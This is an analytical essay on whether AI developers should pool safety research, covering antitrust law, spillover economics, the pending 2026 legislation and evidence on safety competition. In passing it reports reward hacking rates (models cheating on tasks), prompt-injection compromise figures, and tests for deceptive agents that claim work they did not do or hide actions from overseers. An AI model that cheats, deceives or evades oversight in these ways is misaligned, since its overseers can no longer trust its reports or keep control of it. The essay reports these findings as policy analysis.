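Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated a return of 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm, with the ratio between the two having risen from three to four. However, when they used the tax changes to isolate causal effects, the link between spillovers and a firm's market value shrank by two-thirds, although the link with productivity remained. They also found that research by direct competitors was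 associated with fewer patents at a firm, which the 2013 study had not found.

The leading AI developers are probably close to each other on both measures, so each should learn a lot from the others' research and also risk losing sales to it. Neither study looks at safety research separately. Both rely on firms' patents, sales and market values, which would reveal little about how much preventing an attack on a bystander is worth, so the gap for safety research could be wider than they estimate.

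A wide gap is a reason to want more research, but it doesn't show that rivals should do it together, since governments could also increase research through grants or tax credits. And a large measured spillover means firms were already learning a lot from each other, whether or not they had agreed to share.

### Duplicated work and useful repetition

One argument for pooling is that it avoids duplicated work. For example, if six developers each spent $4 million on a test for whether an agent claims to have done work that it hasn't, they would spend $24 million in total. If one team built the test and all six used it, they would save $20 million, which they could spend on a danger that nobody has a test for yet.

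But suppose each test has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw that lets a deceptive model pass. If the six developers keep their tests to themselves, each has a 20% chance of relying on a flawed one. They have paid for six tests, yet nobody has checked anyone else's work. A single shared test is much cheaper and leaves each developer with the same 20% risk, though a flaw would affect all six at once. If two teams build tests independently and every developer uses both, a deceptive model passes only if both are flawed, which has a 4% chance.

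| Independent tests, each shared by all | Total cost | Chance that every test is flawed | Smallest harm that justifies the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | 20% | $5 million |
| 2 | $8 million | 4% | $25 million |
| 3 | $12 million | 0.8% | $125 million |
| 4 | $16 million | 0.16% | $625 million |
| 5 | $20 million | 0.03% | $3.1 billion |
| 6 | $24 million | 0.006% | $15.6 billion |

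The last column assumes there is a deceptive model to catch, and divides the $4 million cost of one more test by how much that test reduces the chance of missing the model. The result is the smallest amount of harm that would justify the test. If the model would do $1 billion of harm, four tests are worth building. But if $900 million of that harm would fall on outsiders, developers that counted only their own $100 million of losses would stop at two. Pooling can therefore remove waste and still leave developers with too few tests.

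The figures in the table also depend on the teams making different mistakes. If all six had adapted the same published method, they might share its flaw, and the later tests would add much less protection than the table shows.

Whether repeating research is wasteful depends largely on how easy the result is to check. Once one team finds a jailbreak, a rival can easily check whether it gets past its own safeguards, so a second team gains little by searching for the same one. A test that finds no deception is harder to trust, because a bad test could give the same result on a deceptive model, so a second team with its own method is worth having.

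Pooling in the 2025 pilot between OpenAI and Anthropic increased the number of independent checks on each model. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes the aim as finding blind spots in each company's own evaluations.

### Taking care when rivals do

A developer that knows how to make a model safer may still not take the time to do it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, explain how competition can cause this. Careful development means more testing, and sometimes delaying a release or abandoning a project. If being first is valuable, a developer that skips these steps can move ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to skip them too. If they all do, they end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

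Askell and colleagues call this a collective-action problem, meaning that all developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They point out that a price war is also one for the firms, yet it mostly benefits customers, and antitrust law rightly protects it. A race to cut safety is different because it can leave both the firms and the public worse off.

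Their model has two developers, each deciding whether to take care. Let p be the chance, in one developer's view, that the other will take care. The first developer will do so if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose a developer's payoff is 10 if it and its rival both take care, 2 if it alone takes care, 8 if it rushes while the rival takes care, and 5 if both rush. The developer then takes care only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will.

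Joint research could lower that threshold. If a shared detector made precautions cheaper and so added 2 to both a and b, the developer would need to be only 20% confident. Working together might also increase its confidence, because each side would see more of what the other was doing. But if rushing ahead of a careful rival were worth 13 instead of 8, no amount of trust would be enough, even with the detector. Something else, such as the threat of a fine or a lawsuit, would have to make rushing less profitable.

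Joint research is only one of four strategies that Askell and colleagues recommend, and they say it must comply with antitrust law. The others are correcting false beliefs about the prospects for cooperation, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high standards. Their main argument is about the level of safety, and they describe companies that agree not to compete on their investment in safety but still compete in research and development. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), defines cooperation as taking appropriate precautions and says that it doesn't require firms to stop competing.

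An agreement on the safety level goes further than sharing research, and the argument supports only an agreement that sets a minimum. A minimum would prevent developers from getting ahead by spending less effort on safety. If the agreement also stopped them from exceeding the minimum, it would remove the incentive to be the safest developer without slowing the race any further.

The argument also depends on speed being valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants to a market sometimes do better, partly because they can learn from the leader's research, and describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. More recent theory is consistent with their argument. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of firms racing to develop advanced AI. Models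 like these show how the pressure could work, but not how strong it is in practice. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that even a responsible laboratory faces rivals that can cut corners to catch up.

### Felstead's case for collaboration

Felstead's 2025 paper combines these arguments in a list of ways developers could work directly with each other and the gains he expects from each.

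| Form of collaboration | Expected gains |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Finds dangerous behaviour that a developer's own tests miss |
| Sharing incidents and near misses | Lets others learn from a failure without repeating it |
| Sharing methods and measurements | Spreads good techniques, avoids repeated work and raises the minimum level of safety |
| Pooling computing power | Speeds up testing and helps smaller developers take part |
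| Building models together for safety tests | Makes it easier to compare results between developers |
| Setting common standards | Raises the minimum and makes systems easier to audit |

He also includes agreements to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold, which he considers much riskier under antitrust law. More generally, Felstead expects collaboration to make developers less hostile to each other and to give each a stake in the others' commitment to safety. He cites a theoretical paper in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that enmity between competing teams can increase the danger of a disaster.

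The list gives no measurements of the gains. To support joint research in general, Felstead cites a passage from a European Union regulation, under which such research is expected to bring progress if the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. By that standard, a safety pool gains more from access to different models than from a second team with the same skills and data.

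Felstead also argues that collaboration would not make the developers' products alike, because each would still have an incentive to build on its particular strengths while following a joint approach to safety. He gives this argument in one sentence and cites no evidence for it. In his 2026 article, he says more cautiously that collaboration "would not necessarily" make the products alike.

The claim is plausible for price, speed and the tasks that each model does best. But critics of pooling worry mainly that developers will stop competing on safety, and a joint approach to safety would make their products more alike in that respect. Felstead doesn't answer this concern, which would require showing that pool members kept developing their own safety methods.

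### Where the public-good argument is weakest

Safety knowledge meets the first part of the definition of a public good, since any number of developers can use the same method at once. The researchers and computing power needed to produce it can't be shared this way, because a team studying deception can't spend the same hours on biological weapons risks.

The second part of the definition, that nobody can easily exclude others, is only partly true of safety knowledge. Blomquist and colleagues accept that intellectual property can restrict access to safety advances for a time, though they expect the knowledge to spread eventually. They use the term "club good" for something that many can use at once but that outsiders can be denied, such as an academic journal. A private pool produces club goods. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's members share warnings with each other that a developer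 outside the Forum may never see. A supporter who argues that safety knowledge should benefit everyone therefore has to explain why only members should receive it.

The underfunding argument is also weaker where safety helps sell the product. If the $50 million detector would bring one large developer $60 million in extra profit, it would build the detector alone. Underfunding should be worst for work that protects only outsiders.

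Some safety research also makes models more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, and developers have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. Askell and colleagues add that research results, data and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans. A voluntary pool is therefore likely to receive the work with the least commercial value. That limits what the pool can achieve but also makes it less harmful to competition, because this is the work that developers were least likely to fund in order to compete.

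### What a private pool adds to publication

Much safety research is already available to everyone without an agreement to pool it. Blomquist and colleagues describe open-access preprints, which researchers post before formal review, as a long-standing norm in the field. Askell and colleagues observed in 2019 that direct collaboration on AI research was fairly limited and that researchers collaborated far more by building on each other's open work. Publishing research also makes it available to universities and smaller developers, and lets people with no stake in the result look for mistakes.

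A private pool lets developers share information that is dangerous to publish. If a developer finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, it can warn the other companies privately, so they have time to fix the problem before attackers learn of it. Developers can also share detailed tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, where the questions themselves may be useful to someone trying to build one.

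Pooling can also give researchers access to models that no developer would release for a paper. A team that has published a deception detector may not know whether it works on a rival's unreleased model. The 2025 pilot gave researchers less of this access than it could have, because the companies tested only models already public. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason, but he offers no evidence.

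Developers can also use a pool to plan ahead. A paper appears after the work is finished, and by then five other teams may have spent months building the same test. If the teams had talked first, they could have built two different tests and spent the remaining money elsewhere. They could also have told each other about methods that failed, which companies have little commercial reason to write up.

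Dividing up research topics in advance prevents more duplicated work than other forms of pooling, but it also poses the greatest risk to competition, because some teams stop working on a problem before anyone knows which approach would succeed. Developers can warn each other about a jailbreak, or test each other's unreleased models, without stopping any of their own research.

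## The view that it depends on what rivals agree to share

A middle view is that sharing what developers know affects competition differently from agreeing on what they do. Three developers that share a deception detector can still compete on how carefully they use it, and the most careful can tell its customers so. But if they agree on how much testing each will do, none can get ahead by being more careful, even if they share no findings.

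### Why agreeing on the level is different

Suppose two developers sell agents, and each decides what share s of its agents' work to check for deception. Checking costs a developer $5 million × s² and saves it $2 million × s in refunds and lawsuits. Customers can see how much each developer checks, so the one that checks more takes $4 million × the difference in s from its rival's profit.

A developer that chooses on its own counts both gains, so it checks until 2 + 4 = 10s, which gives 60%. If the two share research that cuts the cost to $3.75 million × s², the equation becomes 2 + 4 = 7.5s, and each checks 80%. But if they also agree on a common level, neither can take sales from the other, and the $4 million gain disappears. The pair then profits most when 2 = 7.5s, or at about 27%.

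The result changes if customers care more about speed. Suppose checking slows the agents down, so that a developer loses $1 million to its rival for each unit of extra checking.

| Arrangement | Level if customers reward safety | Level if customers reward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate research, each chooses its own level | 60% | 10% |
| Shared research, each chooses its own level | 80% | 13% |
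| Shared research, common level | 27% | 27% |
| Shared research, agreed minimum of 27% | 80% | 27% |

Sharing the research raises the level in both columns. Fixing a common level helps only where competition was pushing safety down, and a minimum level works just as well there. Askell and colleagues had this situation in mind. But none of these levels includes harm to outsiders. If checking everything would also prevent $10 million of harm to other people, the best level for society would be 100%.

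The distinction between sharing knowledge and agreeing on a level of safety matters less when safety depends mostly on knowledge. If a detector cost almost nothing to run, every developer that had it would run it all the time. They would be equally safe without having agreed to be, and a developer could get ahead only by inventing something better and keeping it private for a while. The example also assumes that the research gets done, although developers might do less of it if they had to share the results.

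### Which forms of pooling leave developers free

Most arrangements that AI developers have tried or discussed leave each developer free to be safer than the rest. The danger usually comes from a promise added to the arrangement.

| Form of pooling | Can a developer still be safer than the others? | Promise that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Yes | To clear safety papers with rivals first |
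| Private warnings | Yes | To fix a weakness only when everyone is ready |
| Testing each other's models | Yes | To let the tested company suppress the results |
| Joint funding | Yes | To pay for no other research on the subject |
| Joint research | Yes, if members can also work alone | To close separate teams |
| Common standards | Yes, if they set only a minimum | To do no more than the standard requires |
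| Agreed safety level | No, unless it is only a minimum | The agreement itself |

Members that exchange warnings may have to keep a weakness secret until all of them have fixed it. This limits what a developer can say for a few weeks, but the developer can still repair its own model the same day.

A standard can discourage extra effort even if it sets only a minimum. Suppose auditors give the same certificate to every developer that passes. A bank comparing two certified agents can't tell that one developer barely passed while the other caught twice as many lies, so the better developer gets little reward for its extra effort. Auditors could avoid this by publishing scores.

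Sharing plans can also affect the safety level, even if no developer promises anything. If a developer tells its rivals that it will test its next model for two weeks, they learn how little testing they need to do to keep up. A research finding, such as that a detector misses one lie in five, does not tell them this. Companies that regularly exchange testing plans may settle on two weeks without agreeing to, and European law can treat this as a concerted practice.

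### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

American officials made a similar distinction for cybersecurity. Companies were reluctant to warn competitors about attacks because their lawyers had told them that doing so might raise antitrust concerns. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission responded with a joint policy statement saying that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing" (quoted in Schnabel and Crane, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Just Security, 2026).

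According to Mondaq, the statement focused on technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not on prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. The agencies built on a 2000 letter in which the Justice Department declined to challenge the Electric Power Research Institute's plan to exchange security information. That plan ruled out discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation.

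A jailbreak fits this model well because it is a technical fact about an existing weakness. A joint project to build a deception detector fits less well, since the detector may be the sort of future innovation that the electricity companies agreed not to discuss. According to Mondaq, the statement also doesn't necessarily resolve questions about cooperation on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

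Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts certain sharing for cybersecurity purposes from antitrust law. Schnabel and Crane think the act may have changed little about what was legal but greatly reassured companies.

### The European exemption for joint research

EU Regulation 2023/1066, in force since 1 July 2023, is a block exemption for joint research, so any agreement that meets its conditions is lawful without a separate assessment. Competitors qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25%. ICLE explains that the European Commission expects the benefits of joint research below that limit to outweigh the harm in most cases. If the competitors' combined share later rises above 25%, they keep the exemption for a two-year grace period.

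The regulation also denies the exemption to any agreement that stops members from doing research, alone or with outsiders, in an unrelated field, or in the same field after the joint project ends. But members may promise not to do separate research on the same subject while the project is running. Three small developers could therefore close their own deception research teams for the length of a five-year project without losing the exemption. On the middle view this is a serious gap, because a separate team might have found a better method in that time.

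In its 2022 draft, the Commission proposed another safeguard for research into entirely new products. It would have exempted an agreement only if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside it, much like the four required by the American safety zone of 1995. Companies objected that they couldn't reliably count their rivals' research efforts, many of which were secret. The Commission dropped this requirement from the final regulation and relied on its power to withdraw the exemption from individual agreements that harm competition in research.

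An agreement among the leading American developers would probably exceed the 25% limit. That wouldn't automatically make it illegal, but the developers would have to assess it themselves under Article 101, perhaps with guidance like that the Commission has given carmakers on lawful cooperation.

### Whether preventing harm can justify a restriction

Developers that agree to restrict competition may defend the agreement by pointing to the accidents it would prevent. The US Supreme Court considered such a defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

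The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether buildings would become less safe. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a company could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The Court also listed safety, along with quality, service and durability, among the things that competition improves.

Under the ruling, companies can still argue that working together on safety gives customers a better product and so strengthens competition. A joint detector that makes agents more reliable for the banks that buy them would be one such benefit. The engineers' rule had no similar benefit, because it only kept clients from comparing prices.

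Protection for outsiders is harder to count as a benefit under the rule of reason. Suppose several developers agree to delay their new models by two months to test whether the models can break into computer networks. The delay costs customers $50 million. It spares them $10 million in damage from their own agents and prevents $400 million in damage from agents that other people control. Society gains $360 million, but only the $10 million clearly counts as a product improvement under the rule, and it is much less than the $50 million cost to customers.

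Courts don't usually calculate this so exactly, but Schnabel and Crane agree that public safety justifications "do not fare well" under this test. The developers could argue that customers also want outsiders protected, so some of the $400 million would count as product quality, though probably not much. Sharing a jailbreak doesn't raise this problem, because it doesn't restrict competition and so needs no justification.

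Article 101(3) is more flexible. It requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefits, and the Commission interprets "consumers" as buyers in the affected market. But under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission also accepts wider benefits from sustainability agreements if the buyers overlap substantially with the people who benefit. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air.

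By the same reasoning, how much of the delay's benefit counts would depend on who the victims are. If the developers' customers would have suffered three-quarters of the $400 million in damage, $300 million of the benefit would count, but little or none would count if most of the victims had never bought an AI product. The condition that some real competition remain would also be hard to meet if all the leading developers had joined.

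### The 2026 dispute over sharing safety information

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. He wrote that the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He also warned that AI agents could become capable of shutting down the internet in as little as six months, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Because he asked for a slowdown and a waiver together, many replies mixed the two subjects.

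Several people, including OpenAI's Chris Lehane, answered that companies could already talk about safety without a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security", as Mondaq reports. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, alluded to the 2014 statement and promised a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous or defective products. Her argument is about companies' responsibility for what they sell, so it doesn't settle whether their researchers may share findings.

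In Just Security, Schnabel and Crane argued in August that legal uncertainty was already preventing useful work. They had developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute and advised the sponsors of the bill they were defending, so they are not neutral. They report that company lawyers can't quickly approve direct contact between researchers, because the legal analysis depends heavily on the facts of each case. Getting an opinion from the agencies often takes months. Companies can limit their liability by registering a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but that requires a formal arrangement, which is poorly suited to urgent warnings.

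Their main example is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model to copy that model's abilities. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation by Chinese laboratories. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it.

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation but were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ICLE. This is good evidence that companies are cautious, but it supports only part of the case. The companies also have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their products. Delays that would make a warning useless are less of a problem for joint research, because developers planning a two-year project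 on deception have time to register it or ask the Justice Department for its view.

A better argument for legislation, as Schnabel and Crane point out, is that agency guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or prevent claims under state law. Judges may still find the guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing development

A joint slowdown raises a different legal question because it limits what companies sell. An article in Lawfare warns that a detailed pause agreement could look like competitors jointly deciding when to release products. A court might treat that as a restriction of output, and therefore as per se illegal. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, a much bigger request than Amodei's waiver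 for conversations.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, stressing that this was his personal opinion. He said regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones work together. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to both the waiver and the standards body because a few companies with shared commercial interests would write the rules, The Indian Express reports.

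Ferguson and Gomez worried about companies left outside, whereas the research argument is about companies inside a pool losing their reason to compete. The remedies can conflict, because admitting every developer would answer much of Gomez's complaint but leave fewer independent research efforts outside the pool.

Schnabel and Crane also defended coordinated delays. If one developer restricts a model with advanced hacking skills to trusted users while another sells a similar model to anyone, the first developer's caution achieves little. A recent executive order also called for giving the government 30 days of access before release. Developers might want to give it more time but hesitate to do so alone. These are arguments for coordinating conduct, so they don't show that joint research needs an exemption.

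In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Their answers, published in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), mostly reject a formal exemption, though many of the experts would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent agencies from weighing lost competition against unrelated benefits. The arguments are useful, but the Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published the answers without names or a count, so they can't show how opinion divides among antitrust experts. The panel also wasn't asked about joint research.

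### The Banks–Schiff bill

U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July, about seven weeks before Amodei's request. The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance about specified dangers, such as weapons development, disruption of critical infrastructure, theft by hostile countries, and AI that escapes human oversight, including through deception. Research into agents that hide their actions from overseers would therefore qualify more easily than research into agents that invent accounting entries.

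The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to protect against these dangers, with at most an insubstantial part of the work serving other purposes. A detector that developers also planned to advertise to banks might fail this test. On the middle view, that result would be sensible because the research with the most commercial value would stay under ordinary antitrust law. But the test could also make a developer reluctant to advertise a safety improvement that began with shared information.

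The U.S. Senate bill separately exempts agreements to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand but wouldn't need its approval, and the notice would stay secret. The exemption for sharing explicitly excludes price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. The exemption for delays has no such clause, although a company would struggle to prove that it fixed prices exclusively to make AI safer.

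The wording of a delay agreement would matter a great deal. Developers who promise not to release a model before June can each keep testing until July, but those who promise to release their models together in June cannot.

An earlier version gave the government more power to protect competition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would have required companies to notify both antitrust agencies and allowed either agency to seek to stop them for "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, once companies have proved their purpose, harm to competition is not enough for the Justice Department to stop them. It must show that their actions are likely to increase the dangers overall.

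The bill made little progress on its own. By late August, the House version had gone no further than its referral to the House Judiciary Committee (FastDemocracy, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). The Senate version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). Schiff and Banks also submitted the proposal to the Senate as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September, Gold reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

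In early December lawmakers expected to release the final defence bill within days. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had agreed to include three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the article did not mention the antitrust exemption. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress.

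The agencies could issue guidance without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department was reportedly considering this in September, but in mid-November the Chamber's experts still spoke of guidance as something the agencies had not yet provided.

### Terms that would preserve rivalry

Under existing law, developers can write an agreement that leaves them free to compete on safety. For a joint project on deception, the most important term would let each member continue its own research on the subject during the project. The European regulation doesn't require this term. Members should also be able to keep private what they discover on their own, though the agreement could require them to warn each other about urgent weaknesses.

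Any common safety standard in the agreement should be a minimum, with members free to test for longer, add precautions or refuse to release a model that has passed. Members also shouldn't tell each other in advance how far they plan to exceed the minimum.

Members need to be free to advertise that they are safer, or customers can't reward them for it. This may be the hardest term to negotiate, because a developer that lets a rival test its unreleased model won't want the failures to appear in the rival's advertisements. One solution would be for each company to advertise only its own scores on a shared test, while an independent body publishes everyone's scores on the same day.

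Finally, the project should publish its results. Until the members had fixed a weakness, it could withhold details that would help an attacker. A fixed deadline, such as 90 days, would stop a member from using security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

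## Whether AI developers compete on safety now

Pooling can weaken competition on safety only if developers already compete on it. Developers compete on safety when they improve it to win customers or keep up with a rival. But they may also improve it to satisfy a regulator, a court or their own staff, which is not competition. The evidence from 2026 suggests that developers do compete on some kinds of safety, mainly those that affect their own customers or cost little to match.

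### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic has set out the most explicit theory of this competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described the safeguards it would add as its models became more dangerous. It published the policy partly in the hope that other companies would introduce similar ones. Anthropic (2026), which announces the policy's third version, calls this a "race to the top" and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies, much like Anthropic, also added classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block requests for help with biological weapons.

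The timing fits the theory, but Anthropic is judging the success of its own strategy, and its rivals had other reasons to act. Governments wanted such frameworks too, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company may also copy a published policy because it is useful, even if it doesn't expect to gain customers.

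Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself provides stronger evidence. In an appendix, the company promises a "significant effort" to match or exceed a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. This commitment doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic can keep this promise only if it knows what its competitors have done. Some forms of pooling could therefore strengthen competition. For example, developers that test each other's models can find out that they have fallen behind.

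In a more recent case of matching, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to accepting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. By December OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluation, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Both companies were under heavy public scrutiny at the time, so Altman may have been thinking of politicians as much as customers.

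### What customers have rewarded

The clearest test of customers' preferences came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement still allowed broad military use.

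In this case a large customer punished a developer for its restrictions, and a rival took the business. Consumers reacted differently, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after the dispute. The restrictions mostly protected people other than Claude's users, so some of the new users may have cared about harm to others. But the app is free to download and the dispute gave Anthropic a great deal of publicity, so the chart doesn't show whether people downloaded Claude because they admired the refusal or because they had just heard of the app.

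Businesses pay much more than most consumers, but their reasons for choosing a developer are also hard to separate. In mid-2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business use of large language models, ahead of OpenAI's 25%. Menlo attributed much of the growth to Claude's skill at writing code. A developer known for safety can therefore lead among businesses even if they chose it for other reasons.

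Even if all buyers said in surveys that safety matters to them, this would be weak evidence that it affects what they buy, because they give up nothing by saying so. A better test would be whether businesses pay more for a safer model or switch to a rival after a failure, though to do either they would need to know which models are safer.

### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known ranking of developers. The institute explains in a summary of the July 2026 edition that it wants to make safety practices comparable and so put reputational pressure on companies. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score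 is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | F |
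| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

The scores vary enough that developers could compete on safety. But of the eight companies graded before, only Meta improved and four declined. If competition were pushing developers to improve safety, most grades should be rising. The comparison with earlier grades isn't exact, because the institute added two indicators on current harms, and experts may expect more of a company as its models become more capable.

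No company did better on existential safety (which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control) than on current harms. This is consistent with developers working hardest on failures their customers notice, but it may also reflect the difficulty of the problem, since nobody has yet shown how to control such systems. The "current harms" area also includes military use, so it isn't purely about customers.

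The index relies mainly on public information, so it can't easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, but gave no example of a decision it had changed.

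A business choosing a model needs information about that model more than about the company's whistleblowing policy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's scores don't certify how individual models perform in use.

Results for individual models became easier to find in late 2026, when the safety company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks, whose questions Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

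Gemini 4 Neon, another Google DeepMind model, cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so a buyer would learn little about either product from a single grade for the company. The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, which was Nvidia's.

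Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, also hopes for a "race to the top". The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it has ties to companies it rates: Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. The tracker is also too new to show whether customers will stop using a model that cheats in half its runs.

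If they do, pooling research on reward hacking could weaken a form of competition that has only just become possible. Sharing the tests would threaten that competition less, because buyers could then compare models more easily.

### The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

The main evidence against a race to the top comes from Anthropic, which proposed the idea. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes its promises to delay a model depend on its competitors' position.

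Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If every competitor with a comparably capable model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

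But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless. Outsiders would be in the most danger in that case, because at least one dangerous model would be on its way and developers would be under the most pressure to keep up. Anthropic argues that this is a collective-action problem, because if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

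In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the rewrite is better evidence of what the company fears than of what competition had already led it to do. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The contents of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, still list the commitments related to competitors.

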